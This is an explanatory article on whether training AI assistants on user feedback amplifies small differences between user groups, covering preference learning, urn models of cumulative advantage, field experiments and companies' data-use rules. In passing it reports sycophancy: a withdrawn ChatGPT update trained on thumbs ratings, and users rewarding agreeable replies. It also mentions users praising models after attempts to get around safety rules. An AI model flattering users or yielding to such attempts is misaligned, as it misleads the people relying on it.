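# Whether personalized AI assistants amplify small initial differences between user groups

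## How does an AI assistant learn from the people who use it?

An AI assistant is a program that responds to requests made in ordinary language, such as requests to draft a letter, explain homework or write code. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two of the best known. Each uses a large language model, which produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. That calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, which training adjusts little by little. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training material: public internet text, data from partner companies, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide.

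Users help shape the assistant they use, some far more than others. A programmer who works with an assistant all day leaves behind much more material than someone who tries it twice a year. If training on that material makes the assistant better for people like the programmer, and a better assistant brings them back more often, a small early difference between groups could grow. Whether this happens depends first on how the things users type can change an assistant, and for which users.

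### Three places where a message can have an effect

Suppose a tenant in Nairobi asks an assistant to write to the landlord about a roof that has leaked since March. The assistant dates the leak to May and writes as formally as a solicitor would. The tenant replies that the leak began in March and that nobody there writes to a landlord so formally.

The complaint first affects the current conversation. The model receives the whole exchange as input each time it replies, so the second draft can have the right month and a warmer tone without any change to the model's parameters. A new chat starts with the original stiff tone because, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out, this kind of adjustment stays within the conversation unless something makes it persist.

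Memory is one way for an assistant to retain what it learns about a user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In 2024 it was a list of saved facts, written mostly when a user asked for it. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what looks useful, and in 2026 it introduced a system built on that process. In the company's example, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water. ChatGPT gave a generic shopping list without memory, but with memory it named a part that fits the diver's own camera and housing. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory can also draw on files, custom instructions and connected apps such as Gmail, though it does not keep every detail.

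Personalization is any adaptation of an assistant's replies to one user, whether through settings, memory or a component trained for that user. Memory may or may not serve the tenant well, but it affects only the tenant's account, so a neighbour with the same leak and landlord still gets the solicitor's letter.

The neighbour's letter improves only if the complaint reaches the third place, the parameters of the shared model that serves all users. For that to happen, the developer has to collect the conversation, train on it and release the resulting version. Many conversations are excluded at the start. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes temporary chats and, by default, everything from business customers. A parent can also switch off training for a linked teenager's account. If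 a user gives a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, however, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out.

Anthropic has similar rules for its consumer products. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on chats if the user's settings allow it, excludes "incognito" chats, and stores rated conversations for up to five years. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that users had to opt in to training before 25 September 2025 and have had to opt out since. As a result, chats from people who never open the settings page may now be used for training.

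These rules govern what a company may use. Developers also filter and select conversations, so a permitted conversation may still not be used for training.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Nobody can write a formula for a good letter to a landlord, so developers use preference learning, which trains a model on signs of which replies people prefer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

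Developers begin by training a language model to follow requests at all. Next they collect comparisons. The model produces two replies to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a reply as input and puts out a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to choices:

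P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that a person prefers A. The probability rises to 73% if A leads by one point and to 88% if it leads by two. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them.

Developers fit the reward model by computing a penalty for each recorded comparison. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the person chose. It is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen reply two points higher than the other reply, and 2.13 if it scored the chosen reply two points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average penalty as small as possible.

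In the basic version of the method, that average weights every comparison equally, whoever made it. A person who has judged a hundred pairs therefore counts a hundred times as much as a person who has judged one, and all the judgments go into one scoring rule for everybody. A group's weight in the average is its influence share, the fraction of the feedback that comes from that group.

In the last step, the assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.) The reward model predicts what people like, and its predictions can be no better than the judgments it learned from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that people make those judgments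 under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Lambert adds that the winning reply only had to beat the other one, so both may have been bad.

### Who supplies the signal

Much of an AI assistant's training signal comes from paid raters rather than users. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. The developer and a data vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers the raters' judgments in weekly batches. A smaller contract may run for six weeks and cost about half a million dollars. Lambert considers it an open question in the field who these raters are and whether they apply the instructions or their own values. A user's preference affects this data only if a rater happens to share it or the instructions ask for it.

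One way users contribute is by giving explicit feedback, such as rating a reply with a thumbs-up or choosing between two replies that the app shows side by side. Few users do this, but developers still train on the feedback they get. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a signal based on thumbs ratings to the training of a ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew.

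Implicit feedback is a preference that the developer infers from a user's behaviour, such as an edit, a rephrased request or a return visit. It is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, and at least one company uses it to retrain its model quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turn users' responses to its model, Composer, into reward signals, update the model's weights, test the result for regressions and release it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial of one version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

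Mouse movements and gaze carry some information about which replies people prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded both from 59 paid participants as they read chatbot replies. A reward model that saw only the text picked the preferred reply of a pair 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, which still leaves about one guess in three wrong. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a user who closes the chat after the first draft may be satisfied or fed up. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) distinguishes purchases from complaints in the chat. A purchase shows that a recommendation worked, but purchases are rare and come late, while a complaint can also reveal what went wrong.

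Assistants also learn from their developers' written rules. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Lambert describes, a language model takes the place of a person and picks which of two replies better fits a principle from a written list. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For mathematics or code, where a computer can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly, without using anyone's preferences.

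Training combines these signals, and the developer decides how much weight each one gets. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, agreement with the Model Spec, safety and whether users like the replies, and states that their relative weights shape the assistant's behaviour. The weight given to user ratings therefore limits how much any group can change the assistant through its ratings. If that weight is small, a group could supply nearly all the ratings and still have little effect.

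### Training on the follow-up message itself

The tenant in Nairobi gave no rating, but the reply to the first draft contained the useful information. Until recently, developers had no simple way to train on such a message without first turning it into a score or a comparison. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) propose a simple method that needs neither ratings nor a reward model.

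Their starting point is that a model can usually correct itself once it has the complaint as part of its input. So they run the same reply through the model twice, once with only the original conversation and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For every token they compare the two probabilities:

advantage of a token = log (probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers YES but adds that water is wet, and the user objects. The extra words are less probable given the objection, so their advantage is negative and training makes them rarer. Tokens with a positive advantage become more common. The model is in effect learning from what it would have written with hindsight, hence the name self-distillation. When the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, the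 probabilities with and without that message are nearly equal, and training changes almost nothing.

Experiments with this method used about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection of roughly 3% of a larger public set of chat logs, chosen for signs of feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Each figure is one score for the whole model, so it doesn't measure whether the people who wrote the follow-ups gained more than anyone else.

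WildFeedback could not use some 6,000 of its around 20,000 conversations because the user never wrote a second message. An assistant trained this way learns nothing from someone who gets a poor answer and leaves, and this gap bears on group differences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also used the method for personalization. They trained a model on the follow-up messages of a single simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 interactions its replies beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. Another language model played both the user and the judge, and real people are surely less consistent. The update rule is the same in both experiments, so whether one person or everyone notices the change depends on whether the rule is applied to a personal copy of the model or to the shared one.

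To decide which parts of a complaint should change the model's default behaviour, Li and colleagues sort each piece of feedback by its relation to the original request. Some pieces name something any valid answer needed, some name an optional refinement, and the rest give no usable direction. Under their scheme, the month in the tenant's letter is a requirement, so the correction goes into the model's default behaviour. The tone is a refinement, so feedback on it trains a separate component that applies it only where it seems to fit. This split makes sense because the wrong month is an error for every tenant, while a tone that suits users in Nairobi may annoy users in Munich.

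### Influence and benefit

A comparison of who gains can group users by language, country, age, whether they are new to the technology, or whether they are light or engaged users. Engaged users use an assistant or rate its replies much more often than average. These groups overlap, so the tenant may be a Swahili speaker, a novice and a light user at once. Evidence about one of these groups does not automatically apply to the others.

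A group's influence is how far its feedback changes the shared model, and its benefit is how much its members gain from using the assistant, for example in correct answers or time saved. A group can have one without much of the other. A firm on a business contract gets each improved version of ChatGPT, but its conversations are not used for training by default, so its staff benefit while having almost no influence. Paid raters, by contrast, shape an assistant that they may never use for their own purposes.

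A group's influence over the model affects how much it benefits mainly when groups want different things. If heavy users complain about wrong dates, light users get correct dates too. But complaints about tone may move the shared model towards the tone heavy users like, and whether that helps or hurts the tenant in Nairobi depends on how close that tone is to the way people there write to a landlord.

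## What is cumulative advantage, and how can it be tested?

If one group has more influence over an assistant than another, the assistant amplifies that difference only when the lead itself brings further gains. Otherwise, the lead can last for years without growing. Sociologists have studied this kind of process since 1968, when Robert K. Merton observed that well-known scientists get more recognition than obscure ones for similar achievements. The recognition attracts resources, which help them achieve more and so earn more recognition. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Rigney's *What Is the Matthew Effect?* covers the effect in economics, politics and education as well as science.

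The more general name is cumulative advantage, a process in which having more of something now causes a larger gain of it later, so an early lead grows. Merton did not expect such growth to continue without limit. In a later essay that Bask and Bask quote, he warned that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading". A lead that doubles this year and next may well stop doubling after that.

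By 2006 sociologists were using the term "cumulative advantage" in several senses, and Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich wrote a review to distinguish them. Bask and Bask draw on it to describe a process "capable of magnifying small differences over time", which makes it hard for whoever is behind to catch up. Kurlychek and Johnson (2019) separate two of the senses. In one, disadvantage compounds like credit card debt, where the amount owed determines how much is added each month. In the other, a fixed characteristic such as race affects a person's chances throughout life, both directly and indirectly. This second sense emphasizes lasting differences between groups rather than growing ones.

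The distinction matters for assistants because gaps with different causes can look alike. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of factual questions correctly in English and 70% in Swahili. If the figures are the same three years later, the gap has persisted. If they have instead become 90% and 72% because publishers put far more new text on the web in English than in Swahili, the gap has grown, but English speakers' initial advantage with the assistant did not cause the growth. The growth would be cumulative advantage only if English speakers' earlier use supplied the feedback that improved the assistant's answers in English, and the better answers then led to more use and more feedback.

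Causes other than the initial gap can produce a large difference between groups. The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) points out that small effects of discrimination in hiring, evaluation, promotion and pay can add up to a substantial difference, even if employers discriminate by the same amount at every step and ignore how far behind a worker already is. It is therefore useful to ask whether a growing gap would have appeared even if the two groups had started level.

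### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap between two groups is the difference between their figures, and the relative gap is the ratio. *What Is the Matthew Effect?* illustrates both with two bank accounts that earn 10% a year, one starting with $1,000 and the other with $100. After ten years they hold $2,594 and $259. The absolute gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, while the relative gap is still ten to one. Both savers are richer, so a gap can grow without anyone losing money.

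The absolute and relative gaps between groups can also move in opposite directions. For example, an assistant might save heavy users 60 minutes a week and light users 20, and a year later save them 90 and 40. The absolute gap would have grown from 40 minutes to 50, but the ratio would have fallen from 3 to 2.25.

With error rates, the absolute gap between groups often shrinks while the relative gap grows. If errors fall from 10% to 2% for one group and from 20% to 6% for another, the absolute gap shrinks from ten points to four, but the ratio between the groups rises from 2 to 3. The relative gap also depends on whether researchers count errors or correct answers. In the same example, correct answers rise from 90% to 98% and from 80% to 94%, so the ratio between the groups falls from 1.13 to 1.04. A statement that a gap "grew" therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers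 counted and whether they compared the groups by difference or by ratio.

### The urn model

Mathematicians study cumulative advantage with an imaginary urn of coloured balls. Here each colour stands for a group of users, and each ball for a piece of their feedback. At every step one group gains a ball. The chance that group k gains it depends on the group's current share of the balls, s_k:

P(next gain goes to group k) = s_k^g / (s_1^g + s_2^g + ...)

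The exponent g sets how strongly the present lead affects the next gain. With two groups at 55% and 45%, the leader's chance of the next ball is 52.5% if g is 0.5, 55% if g is 1, and 59.9% if g is 2.

The case g = 1 is the Pólya urn, which *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) treats as a standard model of cumulative advantage. One draws a ball at random and puts it back together with another of the same colour. On average, the leading colour's share stays the same. If an urn holds 55 red balls and 45 black ones, there is a 55% chance that the next ball is red, which raises the red share to 56/101, or 55.45%, and a 45% chance that it is black, which lowers the red share to 55/101, or 54.46%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is exactly 55%.

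The Pólya urn makes early accidents permanent. If it starts with one red ball and one black, the first draw moves one colour's share to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw moves the share by only about half a point. The share therefore eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 55 red balls and 45 black, red ends up in the minority in about 16% of urns, even though its average share over all urns remains 55%. An early lead thus lasts and can grow by luck, but the process does not favour the leader beyond the lead it already has.

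The lead grows systematically only if g is above 1, because the leader's chance of the next gain then exceeds its current share. The lead also grows faster when less old material stays in the urn. If all the balls accumulate, one draw with g = 2 raises the leader's expected share from 55% to only 55.05%. The share changes much faster if a developer trains each version of an assistant only on feedback collected since the previous version, because each round then replaces the old shares. With enough feedback to average out luck, the leader's share then changes as follows.

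| Rounds of retraining | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 55.0% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 55.0% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 55.0% | 96.1% |

With g = 2, a modest majority becomes a near monopoly in four rounds. With g = 0.5, the lead almost vanishes, although the leading group still supplies more than half the feedback in every round. The bigger group supplies more feedback in all three columns, so this alone cannot be evidence of amplification.

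In this urn, one group's gain in share is always another's loss. That suits influence share, since all the groups' shares add up to 100%, but not quality of service, which can improve for everybody. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price removed the penalty for failure in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. In his version, a success adds a success ball and a failure adds nothing, much as a paper that nobody cites this month is no less likely to be cited next month. Starting from one ball of each colour, the chance of success is 1/2, rising to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. If we draw from each of 1,000 identical urns until its first failure, about 500 stop without a success, while about ten reach at least 99 successes.

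### Why records of past success do not settle the question

Suppose a company finds in its logs that people who got good answers in January got even more of them in February. Their use of the assistant may have improved it for them, or their requests may have been easier all along.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that a model with cumulative advantage and a model without it can produce statistically identical records of success and failure. The first is the Pólya urn, starting with one ball for success and one for failure. In the second, success changes nothing, and each person has a fixed "talent" p, the probability of succeeding at any attempt, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of two successes in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 in the urn. In the talent model it is the average of p² over all people, which is also 1/3. Someone who has succeeded once succeeds again with probability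 2/3 in both models. In the urn this is because the first success raised the odds, and in the talent model because people who succeed once tend to have higher talent. The two models give sequences of any length the same probabilities, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however many people's records one collects.

This result extends beyond urn models. For any model based on fixed talent, there is a model based purely on past success that produces the same records. The reverse also holds if the effect of talent can change over time. Some of these equivalent models are contrived, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues concede that the hidden variable in them need not behave like talent in the ordinary sense. A researcher may therefore have good reasons from outside the data to prefer one explanation, but a chart of two diverging lines does not favor either.

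Users who quit can also create a false impression of cumulative advantage. Suppose two groups have 100 users each. In both, half the users get a useful reply 90% of the time and the other half get one 50% of the time, so each group averages 70%. Nobody leaves group A, but every month group B loses half of its remaining users from the 50% half. Group B's average rises to 77% after one month and 82% after two because these users make up a smaller share of the group. Group B now leads by 12 points, although nobody's replies have improved.

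*Early-career setback and future career impact* describes the same problem in research careers. If early failure drives out less determined scientists, it may appear to have helped those who remain. The remedy is to keep counting everyone who started, including those who left.

### Three ways to test for it

To find out whether a lead causes later gains, researchers need leads that are unrelated to merit. They can repeat the same process several times from the same starting conditions, assign head starts at random, or study existing cases where people got a head start almost by chance.

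Salganik, Dodds and Watts took the first approach in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so quality could not explain why a song did better in one world than in another.

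Showing listeners the download counts made success more unequal and the winners harder to predict. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The experiment is strong evidence that early success increases later success, but weaker evidence that leads grow systematically, because Pólya urns with g = 1 would also reach different outcomes from the same start.

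Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil (2014) gave some users of four working websites a head start. *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) describes the design. The team donated to 100 randomly chosen projects out of 200 new, unfunded ones on Kickstarter. They gave "very helpful" ratings to a random subset of 305 unrated reviews on Epinions, which paid reviewers according to such ratings. They also gave awards to some of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors and added a dozen signatures each to 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org. The figures below for the last three sites come from the State University of New York (SUNY).

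| Site | What counted as later success | Without head start | With head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | at least one further donor | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | a "very helpful" rating within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | at least one further award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | at least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

Kickstarter projects that received a gift from the research team went on to attract an average of 2.49 further donations, compared with 1.11 donations for projects that received no gift. The team chose the recipients at random, so differences in project quality cannot explain the gap.

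In a further Kickstarter trial, larger head starts helped less than one might expect. Of the projects that received no gift, 32% later found a donor, compared with 74% of those given a gift from one donor, worth 1% of the funding goal, and 87% of those given gifts from four such donors. The first donor thus added 42 percentage points and the next three together added only 13, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The gains may have shrunk partly because the share of projects that find a donor cannot exceed 100%. Still, van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not produce the runaway inequality often blamed on it.

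The effect can also be real but too weak to matter. On Change.org, petitions given extra signatures drew 2.32 more on average and the others drew 1.74, a difference that chance could explain. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, therefore ran a larger test. They created and posted 400 petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Excluding people who signed several of the petitions, the petitions that started with 5 signatures gained 0.47 on average and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. This effect was statistically significant, but it took about 150 initial signatures to gain one more. Even 59 signatures were far too few to put a petition on the site's "popular" list, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing other people's signatures. The added exposure from being listed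 could make the overall effect stronger.

These online trials lasted weeks or months. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed young scientists in the Netherlands for years after they applied for an early-career grant. The Dutch science funder scores each application and funds only those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally good, so which of them get the money is nearly a matter of luck.

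Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Excluding the first grant of €250,000, winners had received an average of €40,000 more funding than losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight. Winners with neighbouring ranks did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did losers, so the jump occurred only at the grant cutoff. Winners were also more likely than losers to become full professors (28% compared with 19%).

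Bol and colleagues then looked for the reason. Winning did not noticeably increase the scientists' publications or citations, but it did make them more likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied, compared with only 40% of the narrow losers. About a quarter of the losers who applied were successful, so if 59% of the losers had applied and done equally well, roughly 15% would have won a grant instead of 10%. That would close about a third of the gap. The rest must come from winners doing better once they applied, whether because the first grant impressed reviewers or because it gave the winners time to write a better proposal.

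The size of the effect varies widely. In pooled data from six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants who narrowly won a grant obtained a later one, compared with 18% of those who narrowly lost. Most of this difference seems to arise because winners were more likely to apply again. An advantage in one outcome also does not necessarily lead to an advantage in others. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British grant winners later raised more research income but showed no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won did gain in citations.

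### What has to hold for an AI assistant

A donor on Kickstarter sees that a project has support and adds to it. An assistant's users cannot see how much influence their group has had, so any advantage has to pass through the training of the shared model and come back as better service. For an early lead to feed itself in this way, four links must all hold:

1. Groups differ in how much influence their feedback has on the shared model.
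2. That influence turns the model towards what the more influential group wants.
3. The better service raises that group's later use or feedback relative to other groups.
4. The gap keeps growing from round to round instead of settling.

A group that gives more feedback does not necessarily have more influence over the assistant, because the developer can weight each group's feedback differently or ignore it. Unequal influence favours one group only where the groups want different things. For example, groups may prefer different tones in a letter, but they all want its dates to be correct.

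The least obvious step is that better service leads to more feedback. The Dutch grants offer some support by analogy, since success there made people more likely to take part again. But satisfied users may also have less to say. An assistant that learns from complaints, as in the experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues, would receive fewer from a group once it had fixed that group's problems. A larger share of the complaints would then come from the neglected group, which would shift the model back toward that group's needs. This correction fails if neglected users leave instead of complaining. A difference in use between two countries is not enough to show that better service leads to more feedback, because income or internet access may explain the difference.

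Even when the loop is complete, the gap may stop growing. Suppose heavy users have jobs that involve writing all day, which gives them a lead of 10 points in influence share in every round, whatever the assistant does. Suppose also that better service adds 40% of the previous round's lead. The lead then goes from 10 points to 14, 15.6 and 16.2, and settles just below 17, so the assistant has amplified the original difference by about two thirds. If instead each round's lead were 40% larger than the last, the figures would be 10, 14, 19.6 and 27.4. Both cases give a lead of 14 points after one round of retraining, so comparing an assistant before and after a single update cannot show whether the gap will settle or keep growing.

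## Whose feedback reaches the model?

An early lead can feed itself only if one group has more influence over the shared model than another. A group gains influence by having more members, by using the assistant more, by commenting on its replies more often, or because the developer's rules admit more of its conversations to training. These advantages multiply:

feedback from group k = N_k × u_k × f_k × e_k

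Here N_k is the number of users in the group, u_k is the average number of conversations per user, f_k is the fraction of those conversations that contain feedback, and e_k is the fraction of that feedback eligible for training. The group's influence share is the result divided by the total for all groups.

Suppose programmers make up 55% of an assistant's users. Each has 20% more conversations than other users and a 20% higher feedback rate, and the same fraction of everyone's feedback is eligible. The programmers then supply 0.55 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.792 units of feedback and everyone else supplies 0.45, so the programmers' influence share is about 64%. These small differences combine to widen the programmers' lead from 10 percentage points in headcount to more than 27 in feedback.

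A minority of enthusiasts can give more feedback than a majority of occasional users. If programmers are 40% of users but each gives three times as much feedback as any other user, they supply 1.2 units to everyone else's 0.6, or about 67% of the total. A count of users by country or age is therefore a poor guide to who shapes the model.

### How often people give feedback

Explicit ratings are rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant used internally by Google's developers. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Even if each rating came from a different developer, about 170 of the 372 left none.

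Nam and colleagues also sampled only people who had made more than ten requests. They took this threshold from the median, so roughly half of the tool's users, those who used it least, could not be selected.

When ratings are this scarce, a few people can supply most of them. Ten developers who each rated one reply every working day would produce 450 ratings in nine weeks, more than twice as many as the whole sample gave.

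Implicit feedback is more common than ratings, but how much more depends on the definition. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed a reply. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, together some 13 times as many as carried a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a broader definition, which included rephrasing a request or asking for something the reply had left out. They labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. Feedback appeared in 30 of the users' 34 second messages and in 85 of their 86 messages from the fifth onward.

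By that definition, nearly everyone who keeps talking gives feedback, so the people who persist have the influence. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, and neutral ones about four. A third of all conversations had only one developer message, so they offered no follow-up to learn from.

The developer also has to find the feedback among millions of ordinary messages. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for this. It found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models should do better. But if a detector misses a larger share of complaints in Vietnamese than in English, or of polite complaints than rude ones, it changes the groups' influence shares even though their members behave the same way.

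### Who speaks up

People are more likely to comment when they feel strongly, which biases what a developer learns from them. Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, give a simple example. Half of all customers would rate a service 1 and half would rate it 2, so the true average is 1.5. If the unhappy customers always post their rating and the happy ones post theirs with probability q, the average posted rating tends towards (1 + 2q)/(1 + q). When q is 10%, that is about 1.09, well below the true average.

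Suppose an assistant disappoints two groups of the same size equally often, but one group complains every time and the other only one time in four. The first group then makes 80% of the complaints, and a developer who relies only on complaints will spend most of their effort on that group's problems.

Guo and colleagues note that giving more weight to people who seldom respond could correct for this bias, if we knew how likely each kind of person was to respond. The size of the bias is hard to measure without data on the people who don't respond. The developer of an assistant has more to work with than a hotel website, because it has logs of conversations that nobody rated. If it knows which group each user belongs to, it can count how often each group rates, but it still has to guess what the users who didn't rate thought.

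Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, give a similar warning about ratings of Claude in *Who's in Charge?* They examined over 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, and caution that these differ from ordinary Claude traffic and may contain too many problem conversations. The mix can also change over time, since users may have fewer basic failures to report as models improve, leaving other kinds of conversation to make up more of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues add that a new model may change who uses Claude and who rates it. That would be one part of a self-feeding loop, but they offer it only as one of several possible explanations for a trend in their data.

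One study looked mainly at conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users hand over personal judgments and decisions to the assistant. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People who want an assistant to agree with them may therefore reward it for doing so, and if the developer trains on those ratings, everyone else also gets a more agreeable assistant.

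Praise in ordinary messages is skewed in another way. Liu and colleagues found that positive feedback was rare and tended to follow slightly more toxic requests. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare models, many of the requests that drew praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it. A developer who trained on praise without checking it would give extra influence to people whose requests the model was meant to refuse.

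None of these studies reports feedback rates by language, country, gender, age or experience, so they cannot show which groups are overrepresented among people who give feedback. Nam and colleagues plan to examine programming experience and familiarity with AI.

### What a volunteer project expected

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and judge which ones should be widely recommended. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, predicted "huge participation imbalances", with too many young, male and technology-savvy contributors. They had not measured this, and comparing videos for a public project takes more commitment than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They did count ratings per contributor, and found that a few people had supplied most of the ratings while the majority had supplied very few.

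Tournesol limits what those few can do. Each contributor pulls a video's public score towards their own opinion, and the strength of the pull depends on R, the number of times they have compared that video with others:

strength of pull = R / (R + 3)

A contributor has half the maximum influence after three comparisons and 75% after nine. Someone who has compared a video a hundred times has about four times the influence of someone who has compared it once. In basic preference learning, the ratio would be a hundred to one. Hoang and colleagues were also considering stronger votes for people from underrepresented communities. Researchers can vary such weights in experiments.

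Tournesol's eligibility rules were less even-handed. To keep out fake accounts, the site counted only verified contributors' video comparisons towards its public scores. Contributors verified their accounts mainly with an email address from a trusted organization, such as the World Health Organization or the Swiss university EPFL; a Gmail address did not qualify. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that this shut out most potential contributors.

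### Whose conversations the companies may use

Commercial assistants also have rules about whose data can be used for training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on their chatbot users' conversations by default, and some offered no way to opt out. For Anthropic, this finding fits the opt-out system that Wheeler dated to September 2025 better than the earlier opt-in system.

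The default covers many paying customers. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for Plus and Pro subscriptions as well as free accounts. Anthropic also treats consumer and commercial products differently. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users of the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether their data is used for training, but did not apply this choice to products for companies, governments and schools. Consumer users still had that choice in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

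Other companies also train on some users' data and exclude others'. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* links training to a setting called Keep Activity. Microsoft has the longest list of exclusions, for its general-purpose assistant, which is also called Copilot.

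| Company | May train on, unless the user opts out | Leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid | business, education and healthcare workspaces; software that connects through its programming interface (API) |
| Anthropic | Free, Pro and Max accounts, including coding sessions | products for companies, governments and schools; API use |
| Google | Gemini chats while Keep Activity is on | temporary chats |
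| Microsoft | Copilot chats of signed-in adults in most countries | work accounts, signed-out users, under-18s and six countries |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Copilot Business and Enterprise |

Excluding business accounts can remove some of an assistant's heaviest users, since people who work with an assistant all day often do so through an employer's account. In the example with 55% programmers, suppose, for illustration, that half of the programmers' feedback comes from business accounts. Their eligible feedback then falls from 0.792 to 0.396 units, and their influence share falls from 64% to 47%. Heavy users who pay for their own subscriptions remain eligible, so the programmers who still influence the model may be mostly freelancers and hobbyists.

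Employees can have some influence through ratings. Anthropic may train on a conversation from a business account if the user rates it, but the account owner can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organization. An accountant's complaint about Claude may therefore be unable to reach the model if the owner has switched them off.

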